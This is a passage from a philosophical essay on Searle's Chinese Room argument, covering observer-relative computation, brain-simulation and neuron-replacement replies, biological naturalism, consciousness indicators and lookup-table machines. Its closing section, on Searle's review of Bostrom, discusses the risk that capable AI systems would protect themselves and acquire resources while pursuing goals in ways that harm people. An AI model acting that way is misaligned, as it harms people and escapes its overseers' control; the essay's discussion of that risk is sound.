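The cake parody doesn't work against this version, because recipes specify their materials. The disagreement is now about step 4. Chalmers thinks that machines running the same program share a pattern of causes and effects among their parts, and that this pattern is what matters for having a mind. A shared pattern is enough for some tasks. A thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a microchip both turn the heating on when the room gets cold, which is enough to keep a house warm if there is a boiler. The repaired argument doesn't prove Searle's conclusion to anyone who doubted it, because whether a pattern could also be enough for understanding is the original question.

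Searle also accused his opponents of a hidden dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things. He argued that if only the program matters, a mind has no essential connection with the brain, and even an immaterial soul could run the program. Functionalists can reply that minds, like clocks, could be made of different materials without being immaterial.

### Whether computation needs an observer

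In his 1980 paper Searle had allowed that everything is a digital computer under some description. Around 1990 he drew a more radical conclusion, that nothing is a computer except in relation to someone who treats it as one. A banknote has a certain mass whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle put computation in the same category as money:

1. To compute is to change symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
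2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. A voltage counts as a 1 only because someone assigns it that role.
3. So whether something computes depends on an observer.
4. Whether someone understands Chinese doesn't depend on an observer.
5. So understanding Chinese can't consist in computing.

Searle also said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules was bound to match the program's structure.

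Putnam had published a more careful argument of this kind in 1988. A simplified version uses a rock that passes through four physical states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, which all differ slightly because the rock is warming in the sun. We want it to run a program that alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. We therefore label the rock's states as follows:

f(s₁) = f(s₃) = A and f(s₂) = f(s₄) = B.

The rock alternates between states labelled A and states labelled B, so under this labelling it has run the program. We could label the four states in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the same minute in the sun can also be read as A, A, B, B or any other sequence of four letters. Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple type in this sense. If so, functionalists who identify minds with programs must accept that rocks have minds.

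Chalmers and Block replied that a system runs a program only if it passes through a suitable series of states and *would* also have done the right thing if it had received different inputs. Suppose our program changes state when it receives a 1 and stays in the same state when it receives a 0. We count a tap on the rock as a 1 and no tap as a 0. If we tap the rock three times while it goes through its four states, the labels still fit. But if we had left out the second tap, the program would have stayed in B, while the rock would still have warmed to s₃, which we labelled A. The rock matched the program only because we chose the labels after we knew what would happen.

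The requirement applies to every rule of the program. If a rule takes state S and input I to state S′, then:

*if the system were in a state labelled S and received an input labelled I, this would cause it to enter a state labelled S′.*

Our program has four such rules, two for each state. The rock at best satisfied the two about receiving a 1, while a laptop running the program satisfies all four.

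A defender of Putnam could say that a missing tap would have left the rock in a slightly different state, which we could have labelled B. Chalmers accepted in 1996 that a similar method works for simple programs, as long as the object contains a kind of clock and keeps a trace of its inputs. But a program's state usually has many parts, such as the contents of each memory cell, so he added that each part must correspond to a separate part of the machine. These parts must also affect one another as the program requires. Rocks and walls don't have anything like this organisation.

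Stricter conditions may exclude current neural networks as well as rocks. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), describes an argument by Derek Shiller that the parts of a system should play their roles because of their own causal powers. Shiller thinks current neural networks don't meet this condition, since an artificial neuron is usually some numbers that a processor fetches when needed.

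Maudlin's 1989 paper raised a different problem. Suppose two machines go through exactly the same motions this afternoon, but one has extra machinery for handling inputs that never arrive, so that machinery never moves. By Chalmers's requirement, only the machine with the extra machinery runs the program. If running the program produces consciousness, then idle machinery determines which machine is conscious. This is hard to believe about an experience such as pain, but much easier to believe about understanding, because someone who understands a story about a hamburger could also have answered questions that nobody asked. The reply to Putnam therefore seems to defend machine understanding better than it defends machine consciousness.

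Searle conceded that a stricter definition might stop his wall from running WordStar, but he thought being a symbol would still depend on an observer. The microwave oven from the previous section suggests otherwise. Its circuit responds the same way to any voltage above a certain level, so it divides a continuous range of voltages into two groups without an observer. An engineer chose the level, but the circuit would keep working if everyone forgot what it was for.

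*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) revives Searle's position. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper states that it doesn't represent his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). He argues that symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process, because an agent that already has experiences, which he calls a mapmaker, must first "alphabetize continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states". If computation requires a mapmaker, it can't be what produces experience in the first place.

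Some philosophers answer that a machine computes because of how its mechanism works, regardless of who observes it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against this account. Supporters of the account allow mechanisms made of different materials to perform the same computation, so they have to treat physically different systems as the same type. The paper concludes that they still need a mapmaker to identify which systems belong to that type.

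This confuses inventing a category with making things belong to it. People invented the category of electrical conductors, which includes copper, seawater and graphite, but seawater conducted lightning long before then. Almost every scientific term ignores some physical differences, so if abstraction made computation depend on an observer, it would make temperature and digestion depend on one too. Lerchner needs a reason why computation is special. The best candidate is that its symbols are supposed to mean something, which again raises the question of where meaning comes from.

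### The brain simulator reply

Schank's program SAM worked nothing like a brain, so researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering questions about a story. They argued that if a machine running this program didn't understand the story, the Chinese speaker couldn't either.

Searle found it odd that supporters of AI would suggest simulating neurons, since they were supposed to believe that we can understand the mind without studying the brain. He wrote, "If we had to know how the brain worked to do AI ..." This is a fair comment on Schank's research programme but not an objection to strong AI, because a simulation of neurons is still a program.

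Searle answered the brain simulator reply by having the man in the room operate water pipes instead of manipulating symbols. The system has a connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives Chinese symbols, he looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has turned them all, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, and he said the man could also operate the pipes in his imagination. He argued that the pipes reproduce the order in which the neurons fire but not the brain's "ability to produce intentional states".

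The systems reply applies to the plumbing as it did to the room. Searle's example is also flawed because neurons make one another fire, whereas his man reads instructions and turns the valves, so most of the causal links run through his eyes and hands. A closer copy would let the water pressure in one pipe open the valves of the next. Many people would still doubt that such a system understands Chinese, but they could no longer object that it reproduces only the order of the events and not how one causes the next. Anyone who denies that it understands has to identify something else in the brain that matters.

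Other critics combined several replies by imagining a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer in its head that simulates a whole human brain. Searle agreed that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols by rule, we would decide it was a clever dummy. He thought we credit dogs and apes with minds because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because they are made of the same kind of stuff as we are.

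Learning how something works doesn't usually make us stop thinking it has a mind. Neuroscientists might one day explain everything a person does in terms of cells and chemicals, and we would still think the person had thoughts. Searle could say that we know from our own case that cells can produce thoughts, but have no such knowledge about programs. That gives us a reason to be less sure that the robot has a mind, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks one.

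### Simulation and duplication

In his best-known argument on this point, Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and one of a five-alarm fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding "actually understood anything".

The examples are well chosen, but others point the other way:

| What a computer simulates | Does it produce the real thing? | Why |
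|---|---|---|
| A rainstorm | No | Rain is water. |
| Digestion | No | Digestion breaks down food. |
| A curry | No | Nobody can eat it. |
| A pocket calculator | Yes | It gives the sums and their answers. |
| Money | Yes | People can spend digital money. |
| A mind | Disputed | |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the source of the curry, calculator and money examples, explains the difference using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what a system computes, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A simulation reproduces a thing if it copies the level on which that thing depends. Calculation depends on the steps or their results, and a curry depends on its ingredients. Searle's argument works only if understanding, like a curry, depends on what it is physically made of, and he can't assume that without assuming his conclusion.

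Some people make the opposite assumption when they say that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth objects that they take for granted that a simulated person can feel anything.

An artificial heart is made of plastic and metal instead of muscle, but it isn't a simulation, because it pumps real blood. A computer model of a heart pumps nothing, however detailed it is. Searle could accept all this, since he allowed that other materials might have the brain's powers. Whether a computer running a brain program is more like the artificial heart or the model depends on what the brain does that corresponds to pumping. Much of the brain's work is sending signals to muscles and glands, and a computer connected to the right nerves could send them too. The computer may have understanding if understanding is part of the process that works out which signals to send,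 but it may not if understanding is a further product of the brain's chemistry, as milk is a product of the mammary glands.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film or written description of a brain isn't conscious. It also accepts that a machine that only copies a person's outward behaviour may lack whatever internal mechanism consciousness requires. But it denies that these cases tell us anything about a machine with the brain's causal organisation, which includes how its parts would respond if someone interfered with them. Functionalists have a better case if they base consciousness on this organisation rather than on a program in Searle's sense. Their claim also becomes more demanding, because two computers could produce the same answers while only one had the required organisation.

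### Replacing neurons one at a time

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested another test in his 1980 commentary on Searle. Suppose surgeons replace your brain cells with microchips, one by one, and each chip does exactly what the old cell did. You would go on talking just as you do now. Pylyshyn argued that if Searle is right that only certain materials have the brain's powers, at some point you would stop meaning anything by what you said.

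Chalmers developed this into an argument about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He called it the argument from fading qualia (1995):

1. A chip can replace each neuron and affect its neighbours exactly as the neuron would have.
2. The person's behaviour and the organisation of the brain therefore stay the same throughout.
3. Suppose that the brain has no experiences once it consists entirely of chips. Then the experiences either vanish suddenly, when surgeons replace one particular neuron, or fade gradually.
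4. It isn't plausible that one neuron out of billions could make all the difference.
5. If they fade, there is a stage at which the person sees only a faint pink but sincerely reports a bright red. The person is thinking clearly and paying attention, yet is completely wrong about his own experience.
6. It isn't plausible that anyone could be so wrong in this way.
7. So the brain made of chips probably has the same experiences as the original.

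Searle discussed a similar operation in 1992 and thought several outcomes were possible. In one, you lose your sight while the chips keep your behaviour normal. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to shout that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object.

This story conflicts with Chalmers's second step. Wanting to shout is a new thought, and a new thought should involve some change in how the brain is working. By hypothesis there is no such change, since every chip does what its neuron would have done. Searle would have to say that the thought occurs without one, which is awkward for someone who held that brain processes cause all our thoughts. He could say instead that the person stops having experiences and doesn't notice.

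Block makes the second reply. He argues, as Seth reports, that Chalmers begs the question, because if consciousness depends on biological material, it would be affected as that material disappeared. Seth adds that people often fail to notice changes in their experience. But missing a detail in a picture is a much smaller mistake than missing the loss of all colour, so Chalmers's sixth step still has some force, though as a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof.

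Other critics dispute the first step. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Seth also cites research by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) suggesting that neurons fire some of their spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which would make their signals partly a by-product of keeping themselves alive. Godfrey-Smith has argued that non-living parts would inevitably change how the brain works inside and how the person behaves, in which case we have no reason to expect the person's experiences to stay the same.

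These facts make a perfect replacement look very unlikely, but they don't show that an imperfect one would lack anything important. A chip could send the same protective spikes even if it didn't need the protection, and people remain conscious when coffee or a fever alters their brain chemistry. Seth replies that we can't learn much about the real world by imagining operations that are probably impossible. This is reasonable, but the rest of the argument could still be right even if its first step is unlikely in practice.

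Even if the argument succeeds, it needs another step to establish strong AI. The chips in the person's head are connected in a network, and each physically affects its neighbours. A program that simulates the network on an ordinary computer replaces these connections with numbers in memory. Chalmers believed that this preserves the causal organisation, because the contents of one memory location still affect the contents of another through the processor. Someone who shares Shiller's worry about borrowed causal powers could accept the argument for the chips but reject it for the program.

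### Biological naturalism today

Searle called his view biological naturalism. He held that brain processes cause conscious states, which are themselves higher-level features of the brain. He often compared them to the liquidity of water, which no single molecule has. Seth uses the term for a different claim, that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Seth's claim is stricter in one way, since Searle didn't require a thinking artefact to be alive. It is also about consciousness, whereas the Chinese Room was originally about understanding, and a machine might have one without the other.

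Part of Seth's case is that brains differ from computers. A computer has a sharp division between software and hardware, so engineers can move a program to a different machine and get the same results. Seth sees no such division in the brain, where electrical activity, chemistry and the growth of cells constantly affect one another. A program also specifies only the order of its steps, while the exact timing of events may matter in a brain. Keeping software separate from hardware takes energy, because the machine has to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, and Seth takes this to suggest that whatever they compute can't be separated from their material.

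Some artificial devices also lack a clean division. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process like natural selection to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how far their components were from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. If artificial selection can tie a circuit to its surroundings, hundreds of millions of years of evolution could have tied brains to theirs far more closely.

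The positive part of Seth's case starts with perception and works down to the cell:

1. What we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, which it keeps correcting to reduce its prediction errors.
2. The brain also predicts the state of the body, mainly in order to control it. These predictions underlie emotions and moods.
3. The purpose of this control is to keep the organism alive, and individual cells do something similar when they maintain and rebuild themselves.
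4. The process behind our experiences is therefore continuous with the process of staying alive, and we can't detach it from living material.

Seth describes his case as "not watertight", and even philosophers who agree with his conclusion doubt this argument for it. Godfrey-Smith (*Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, 2025) welcomes the biological view but thinks relying on an ambitious theory of prediction is "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner (*Defining Biological Naturalism*) points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Ruffini (*Computation & Consciousness*) thinks the disagreement depends on an ambiguity in the word "computation".

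The fourth step is the weakest. A bird's flight is also bound up with its metabolism, feathers and growth, and no one can fully separate these in a living bird. Aeroplanes fly without any of them, because flight depends on only some of what a bird does. Seth has good evidence that experience and life are intertwined in animals. To conclude that a machine can't have experience without life, he also needs to show that experience differs from flight in this respect.

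In a 2025 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Block asks whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. He distinguishes a *role*, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its *realiser*, the physical mechanism that plays the role. For example, a wine glass is fragile because it breaks when hit. Breaking when hit is the role, and the bonds between the glass's molecules are the realiser. A biscuit can have the same role with a different realiser. Functionalists assume that consciousness is like fragility, so that anything with the right role has it. Block thinks they have neglected the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological realiser. He also sees a tension between our reasons for attributing consciousness to AI systems and to animals. If roles matter most, sophisticated AI systems are better candidates than simple animals, but if realisers matter most, simple animals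 are the better candidates.

Lerchner agrees with Seth and Block that computation isn't sufficient for consciousness, but he doesn't think consciousness has to be biological. He writes that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution and never its "syntactic architecture". This is very close to what Searle said about Martians with green slime in their heads.

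### Looking for indicators of consciousness

In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues started from the opposite position, taking computational functionalism as a working assumption. They asked which computations leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, and compiled fourteen indicators from several of these theories. According to global workspace theory, for instance, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when a central workspace of limited capacity makes it available to all of them. An AI system satisfies the corresponding indicators if it has separate modules, a bottleneck between them and a way of broadcasting the information that passes through the bottleneck. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that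 satisfied the indicators.

Examining how a machine works has a clear advantage over asking it whether it is conscious, because a language model can learn what to say from human-written training text. But the results depend on the working assumption of functionalism, and Seth notes that Butlin, Long and colleagues acknowledge this. If Seth is right, a machine could satisfy all fourteen indicators and experience nothing. The indicators can therefore help someone who already accepts functionalism decide which machines to worry about, but they can't show that functionalism is true.

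Many AI researchers seem to expect conscious machines. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. But AI researchers have no special expertise in whether computation is enough for consciousness.

### What evidence could separate the two sides

If we changed what a person's brain is made of but kept its organisation the same, asking them what it is like would not settle whether their experiences had survived. Their answer comes from the organisation, so it would not change. Chalmers would take the answer as a sign that the experiences had survived, while Block would expect the same answer even if they hadn't.

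Researchers can test some of the less central claims. Seth describes mathematical measures of whether one level of a system is *causally closed*, meaning that someone who knows and can change what happens at that level would gain no further control over the outcome by going into finer detail. Ordinary software is closed by design, which is why programmers can ignore individual transistors. If the firing of neurons were also closed, Chalmers's replacement chips would need to copy only the firing; otherwise, they would have to copy the chemistry as well. These measures would show how much detail a copy needs to behave like a brain, but not whether it would have experiences.

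Another approach is to study anaesthetics, which remove consciousness temporarily. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that they work by disrupting electrical fields that mitochondria, the structures that release energy in cells, produce as part of their metabolism. If he is right, biological naturalists have a specific mechanism to investigate. Functionalists can point out that anaesthetics also disrupt communication between parts of the brain. To find evidence favouring one side, researchers would need a drug that disrupts only the fields or only the communication, and would then test whether it removes consciousness.

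Cerebral organoids are small clusters of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. They have living neurons but usually have no body and perform very few tasks. Evidence that one was conscious would support the view that the material matters more than sophisticated processing, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether an organoid is conscious.

A sufficiently capable computer could disprove some forms of biological naturalism. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes a version on which computers can't reach some level of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. If people who hold this view say which abilities they mean, an ordinary computer that acquired those abilities would prove them wrong. Searle's version can't be disproved this way, because he granted the machine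 every ability from the start.

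## Whether intelligent behaviour requires understanding

Because Searle granted the machine every ability, his argument puts no limit on what programs can do. An engineer could accept the whole argument and still expect to build AGI within a year. The Chinese Room gives us a reason to think AGI is difficult only if we also assume that a machine must understand in order to perform as well as people do.

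### The missing premise

With that premise added, the argument is:

1. Running a program is never enough for understanding.
2. Nothing can perform as well as people across most intellectual tasks without understanding.
3. So running a program is never enough to perform that well.

If some program made every machine that ran it perform this well, then by step 1 something could run the program without understanding anything and still perform as well as people. Step 2 rules this out, so no such program exists.

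Searle argued that a man could run the program without understanding (step 1). He couldn't accept that answering so well requires understanding (step 2), because the man in his story does it without understanding. Someone else could accept both steps by treating the room as a supposition. They would argue that if the program existed, a man could run it and answer well without understanding, and since nobody can do that, the program can't exist.

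This version is consistent, but step 2, the linking premise, counts against AI only while machines fail to perform as well as people. If a program did perform as well, anyone who accepts step 2 would have to conclude that running it produces understanding, and so give up step 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes held that speech was sufficient for attributing a mind to someone, and Turing in effect agreed, at least about intelligence.

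A weaker premise would be that a machine could perform well without understanding, but that engineers would find good performance much easier to achieve with it.

Harnad gave some support for such a link. He asked how anyone could know that a machine would pass the Turing test without using sensory and motor abilities, since no clear line separates understanding Chinese from the rest of our mental competence. A judge might ask whether a winter coat would fit into a shoebox, or how to get a sofa round a bend in the stairs. People answer such questions by drawing on what they have seen and handled.

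Language models answer many such questions after learning mostly from text. Harnad could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models draw indirectly on sensory experience. But then a machine doesn't need senses of its own to do well in conversation. His suggestion also links performance only to grounding, which he didn't regard as the whole of meaning. So even if he was right about the Turing test, passing it wouldn't require understanding in Searle's sense.

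### The dilemma from evolution

Searle thought that understanding is a biological product of brains, and presumably it evolved. He also thought that a system of water pipes could behave just as we do without understanding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that these views are hard to reconcile. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, so it can't favour a creature that understands over one that doesn't if both would behave alike in all circumstances.

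This gives Searle a dilemma:

1. Either understanding makes a difference to behaviour or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, selection could not have favoured it, and it is a mystery why we have it.
3. If it does, something without understanding would sooner or later behave differently, so the room could not perform as Searle described.

Searle could accept that selection didn't favour understanding for its own sake. Selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and the red colour of blood came with it. Understanding might similarly come with the brain processes that produce intelligent behaviour. But this would make understanding as irrelevant to what we do as the colour of blood is to breathing, and few people believe that their grasp of a question has no effect on their answer.

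He has a better reply to step 3, which is that understanding could contribute to behaviour without being necessary for it. An owl that lost its sight would hunt worse, but bats can hunt in the dark using echoes. Likewise, people might need understanding to answer questions well, while a machine could produce the same answers in another way. For selection to favour understanding, our ancestors only had to do better than rivals who understood less, not better than a clerk with an enormous rule book.

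So the dilemma doesn't refute Searle, but he still has to explain why understanding evolved if mere symbol processing can do everything that understanding can. Perhaps understanding was easier to produce with living cells, or needed less energy. This would support the weaker linking premise for animals, but we could infer little from it about machines, which engineers build from different materials.

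Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, mention another possible answer, which one of them favours. Perhaps people are also purely syntactic beings, and evolution selected those whose mental symbols corresponded to real things. In that case, there was never any understanding separate from symbol processing for evolution to select. Searle would reject this, since he thought it obvious that his grasp of English was more than symbol processing.

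### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up every reply. This may be a clearer case of intelligent behaviour without understanding than Searle's room. Block used it to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

The machine works like this:

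1. Only so many conversations can be typed in an hour. The number is vast but finite.
2. A large team of programmers lists every possible conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. They might write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the second sentence.
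4. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and prints the fourth, and so on.

In a smaller version, the programmers store one reply to each thing the judge might say, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, so the conversations form a branching tree.

Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compared it with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until we learn that his moves come from the grandmasters' intelligence and not his own. Block used the name psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing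 that produces it. This view doesn't require all intelligent beings to work as we do. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently.

Nobody could build the table, though. Suppose that the judge has only 100 sensible things to say at each turn, and that the conversation lasts for 50 turns. The number of entries is then about

100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

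The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one entry, the table would use them all by the fortieth turn and need 10²⁰ universes by the fiftieth. Block considered a much larger estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, based on 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour. He pointed out that programmers could shrink the table by restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by adding conversational tricks, but he admitted that such measures only postpone the explosion in size.

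This didn't worry him, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. His machine likewise refutes the linking premise if the premise is meant to hold in every conceivable case, but not the weaker claim that every machine we could actually build would need to understand in order to perform well.

Critics have also doubted Block's reason for calling the machine unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible weakness is that the machine can't discuss this morning's news if its programmers finished last year. Block replied that an intelligent person can be ignorant of the news, and that the programmers could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for years.

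McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objected that the table needn't come from a team of writers. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating results in advance and storing them. Suppose cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle work out the program's reply to every possible conversation and store the replies in a table. McDermott thought if we credited the original program with mental states, we should credit this optimised version with them too. In his view, people dismiss the table because they look at the simple lookup procedure instead of the table as a whole, much as Searle looked at the man in the room.

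McDermott's objection is a good one against the claim that a table obviously can't be intelligent. But storing an answer isn't the same as working it out. If the original program understood a question about a burnt hamburger, it did so while the table was being filled, perhaps years before anyone asked the question. Block could say that the table echoes the program as Jones echoes the grandmasters. Still, the objection shows that we can't decide whether the machine is intelligent just by noticing how little it does during the conversation.

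### What the rule book must contain

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that someone outside Searle's room can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. A lookup table would need a separate entry for each of the infinitely many pairs, so a finite rule book can't answer all these questions from a table. To answer them all, it must contain a general method, such as multiplying digit by digit and carrying.

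The strict proof requires that the questions have no limit. A judge can type only numbers of limited length in an hour, and Block noted that people can't keep up a conversation for five hundred years either. But a modest limit makes little practical difference. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, while the method children learn for multiplying them fits on a page.

Choi uses this contrast to define intelligence. If a system S can give N(S) independent answers, meaning that none of them helps to predict another, and C(S) is the length of its full description, its *intelligence density* is

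I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

A table of the hundred products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 100, about 6.6, by this length gives a density of roughly 0.01. Larger tables have lower densities, because each new answer lengthens the table but adds very little to the logarithm. A general method stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that such a method *knows* multiplication, while a table has only memorised some of it.

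These arguments imply that the book in Searle's room would need general procedures that work on questions its writers never considered, and ways to keep track of what both parties had already said. His example of a rule about two squiggles makes it easy to imagine the book as a long list of pairs, but no list could produce the conversations he described. The man would spend most of his time on intermediate steps that matched no particular question or answer. SAM already worked a little like this, since it fitted new stories into its scripts, but an unrestricted conversation would require far more.

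It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the systems reply on the grounds that a list of answers can't understand anything. The room in Searle's argument must have a complicated inner organisation, and functionalists think understanding consists of having the right organisation. A machine's fluent conversation is also evidence about how it works, because it rules out the simplest way of faking understanding, which is to look up answers in a list.

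But Searle allowed the book to contain any program, so he could accept all this and reply that general procedures are still rules for changing symbols. Choi also claims to have refuted the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, at least in subjects where we can specify the correct answers. This claim depends on defining meaning as an arrangement of operations that produces correct outputs, but Searle had already granted that the outputs were correct and denied that this was enough. Choi has shown that the book must generalise, but not that generalising amounts to understanding.

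### The other minds reply

If good answers can come from something that doesn't understand, it isn't obvious how we know that anyone else understands. According to the other minds reply, we credit people with understanding because of their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as they do, we ought to credit it with understanding too.

Searle answered that the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that it can't be just a computational process and its output, because these can exist without the mental state. He added that it is "no answer to this argument to feign anesthesia", meaning that his critics shouldn't pretend to doubt something they know from their own case. In his view, cognitive scientists assume that minds are real and knowable, just as physicists assume that physical objects are.

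Searle was right that the reply doesn't refute his argument. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but measles isn't a rash, and other things can cause one. Likewise, behaviour could be evidence of understanding without being understanding itself. But the comparison helps Searle only if he has already shown that the behaviour can occur without understanding, which the systems reply disputes.

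Searle's answer is less helpful for judging a real machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what we should do about extraterrestrials who learn our language but have a different biology. Withholding judgement until we had scanned their brains would be rude and perhaps risky. If we would accept their conversation as evidence of understanding, we need a reason to reject a computer's. Searle's reason was that we know the computer only shuffles symbols, as he also said of the robot with a simulated brain, but we might learn that the aliens only shuffle symbols too.

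We also have evidence about other people besides their behaviour. Their brains resemble ours, which gives us some reason to expect similar minds, and we know they aren't consulting tables of stored conversations. A machine mostly lacks this resemblance to us, but we can investigate whether it uses such a table by looking at how it produces its answers. This seems better than trusting the conversation alone or ignoring it completely.

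Asking a machine whether it understands doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT answered that it understood English words. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT answered yes and added that it lacked genuine comprehension. The two answers can't both be right if they use "understand" in the same sense.

### The Chinese Room as a prediction

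Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined Searle's 1980 paper as one of five famous predictions about AI. They treated any falsifiable claim about future AI as a prediction. The Chinese Room argument seems to contain none, because it sets no limit on how well a machine could perform. They therefore looked for predictions in the intuitions behind the argument, while accepting that an author might not agree with predictions extracted this way.

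One of their examples makes the weaker linking premise explicit. Two otherwise equal teams are trying to build a machine that passes the Turing test. One writes programs for an ordinary computer, and the other builds with brain tissue or something very like it. On Searle's view, only the second team's machine could really understand. If simulating understanding is harder without having it, the second team is more likely to succeed.

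| Prediction | Their verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people to design better AI. | Correct |
| Supporters of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed. | Correct |
| A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions, if all else is equal. | Too early to judge |

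Their evidence for the first two verdicts was that researchers had moved away from symbolic AI. This is generous to the first prediction, because researchers could have changed their methods without help from philosophy, and a claim that something "may help" is very hard to prove wrong.

The case for the second prediction is stronger. Winograd's SHRDLU had symbols with names like "red", "block" and "pick up", and Searle saw that these names could make a program look as if it understood more than it did. Armstrong and colleagues said that the decline of symbolic AI didn't vindicate Searle, and only supported his sense that its designers were missing something. Searle's argument also applies to every program, so it can't explain why one kind of program failed and another did better.

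Since 2014 the evidence on the third prediction has favoured the first team. Language models hold fluent conversations on ordinary computer chips, and nobody has built anything comparable from brain tissue. These models are neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, but programs simulate the networks, and Searle explicitly applied his argument to such simulations. The comparison is uneven because companies have spent far more on chips and programs than on living components. Still, whatever programs lack in Searle's sense has held them back less than we would expect from the weaker linking premise.

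### Machines without motives

Searle also applied his view to the dangers of AI. In 2014 he reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that a machine much more capable than people might pursue its goals in ways that would be disastrous for us. Searle argued that machines have no real beliefs, desires or motives, and so pose no threat of the kind Bostrom feared.

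The usual reply is that harm depends on what a system does. A chess program doesn't want to win in Searle's sense, but it still takes its opponent's queen. A similar program with control of money or machinery could select whatever actions led to a specified result, and those actions could harm people whether or not the program experienced wanting the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside, following his rule book and unaware of the destruction. The example is meant to show that Searle isn't the one responsible, but people would be harmed even if the robot had no motives either.

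Searle's reassurance also depends on the premise that nothing can act effectively towards a goal without real motives, but his own argument prevents him from using it. If a program can produce all the behaviour of someone who understands Chinese, it is hard to see why another program couldn't produce all the behaviour of someone who wants power.

Bostrom's warning doesn't depend on machines having human motives such as resentment or ambition, which Searle's view gives us a reason not to expect. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both usually help to achieve the goal. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was much better as a warning about what such systems could do than as a statement of what they must do. Whether the warning is justified depends on how people build and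 train the machines, not on whether Searle is right that they lack motives.

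## Whether common sense can be written as rules

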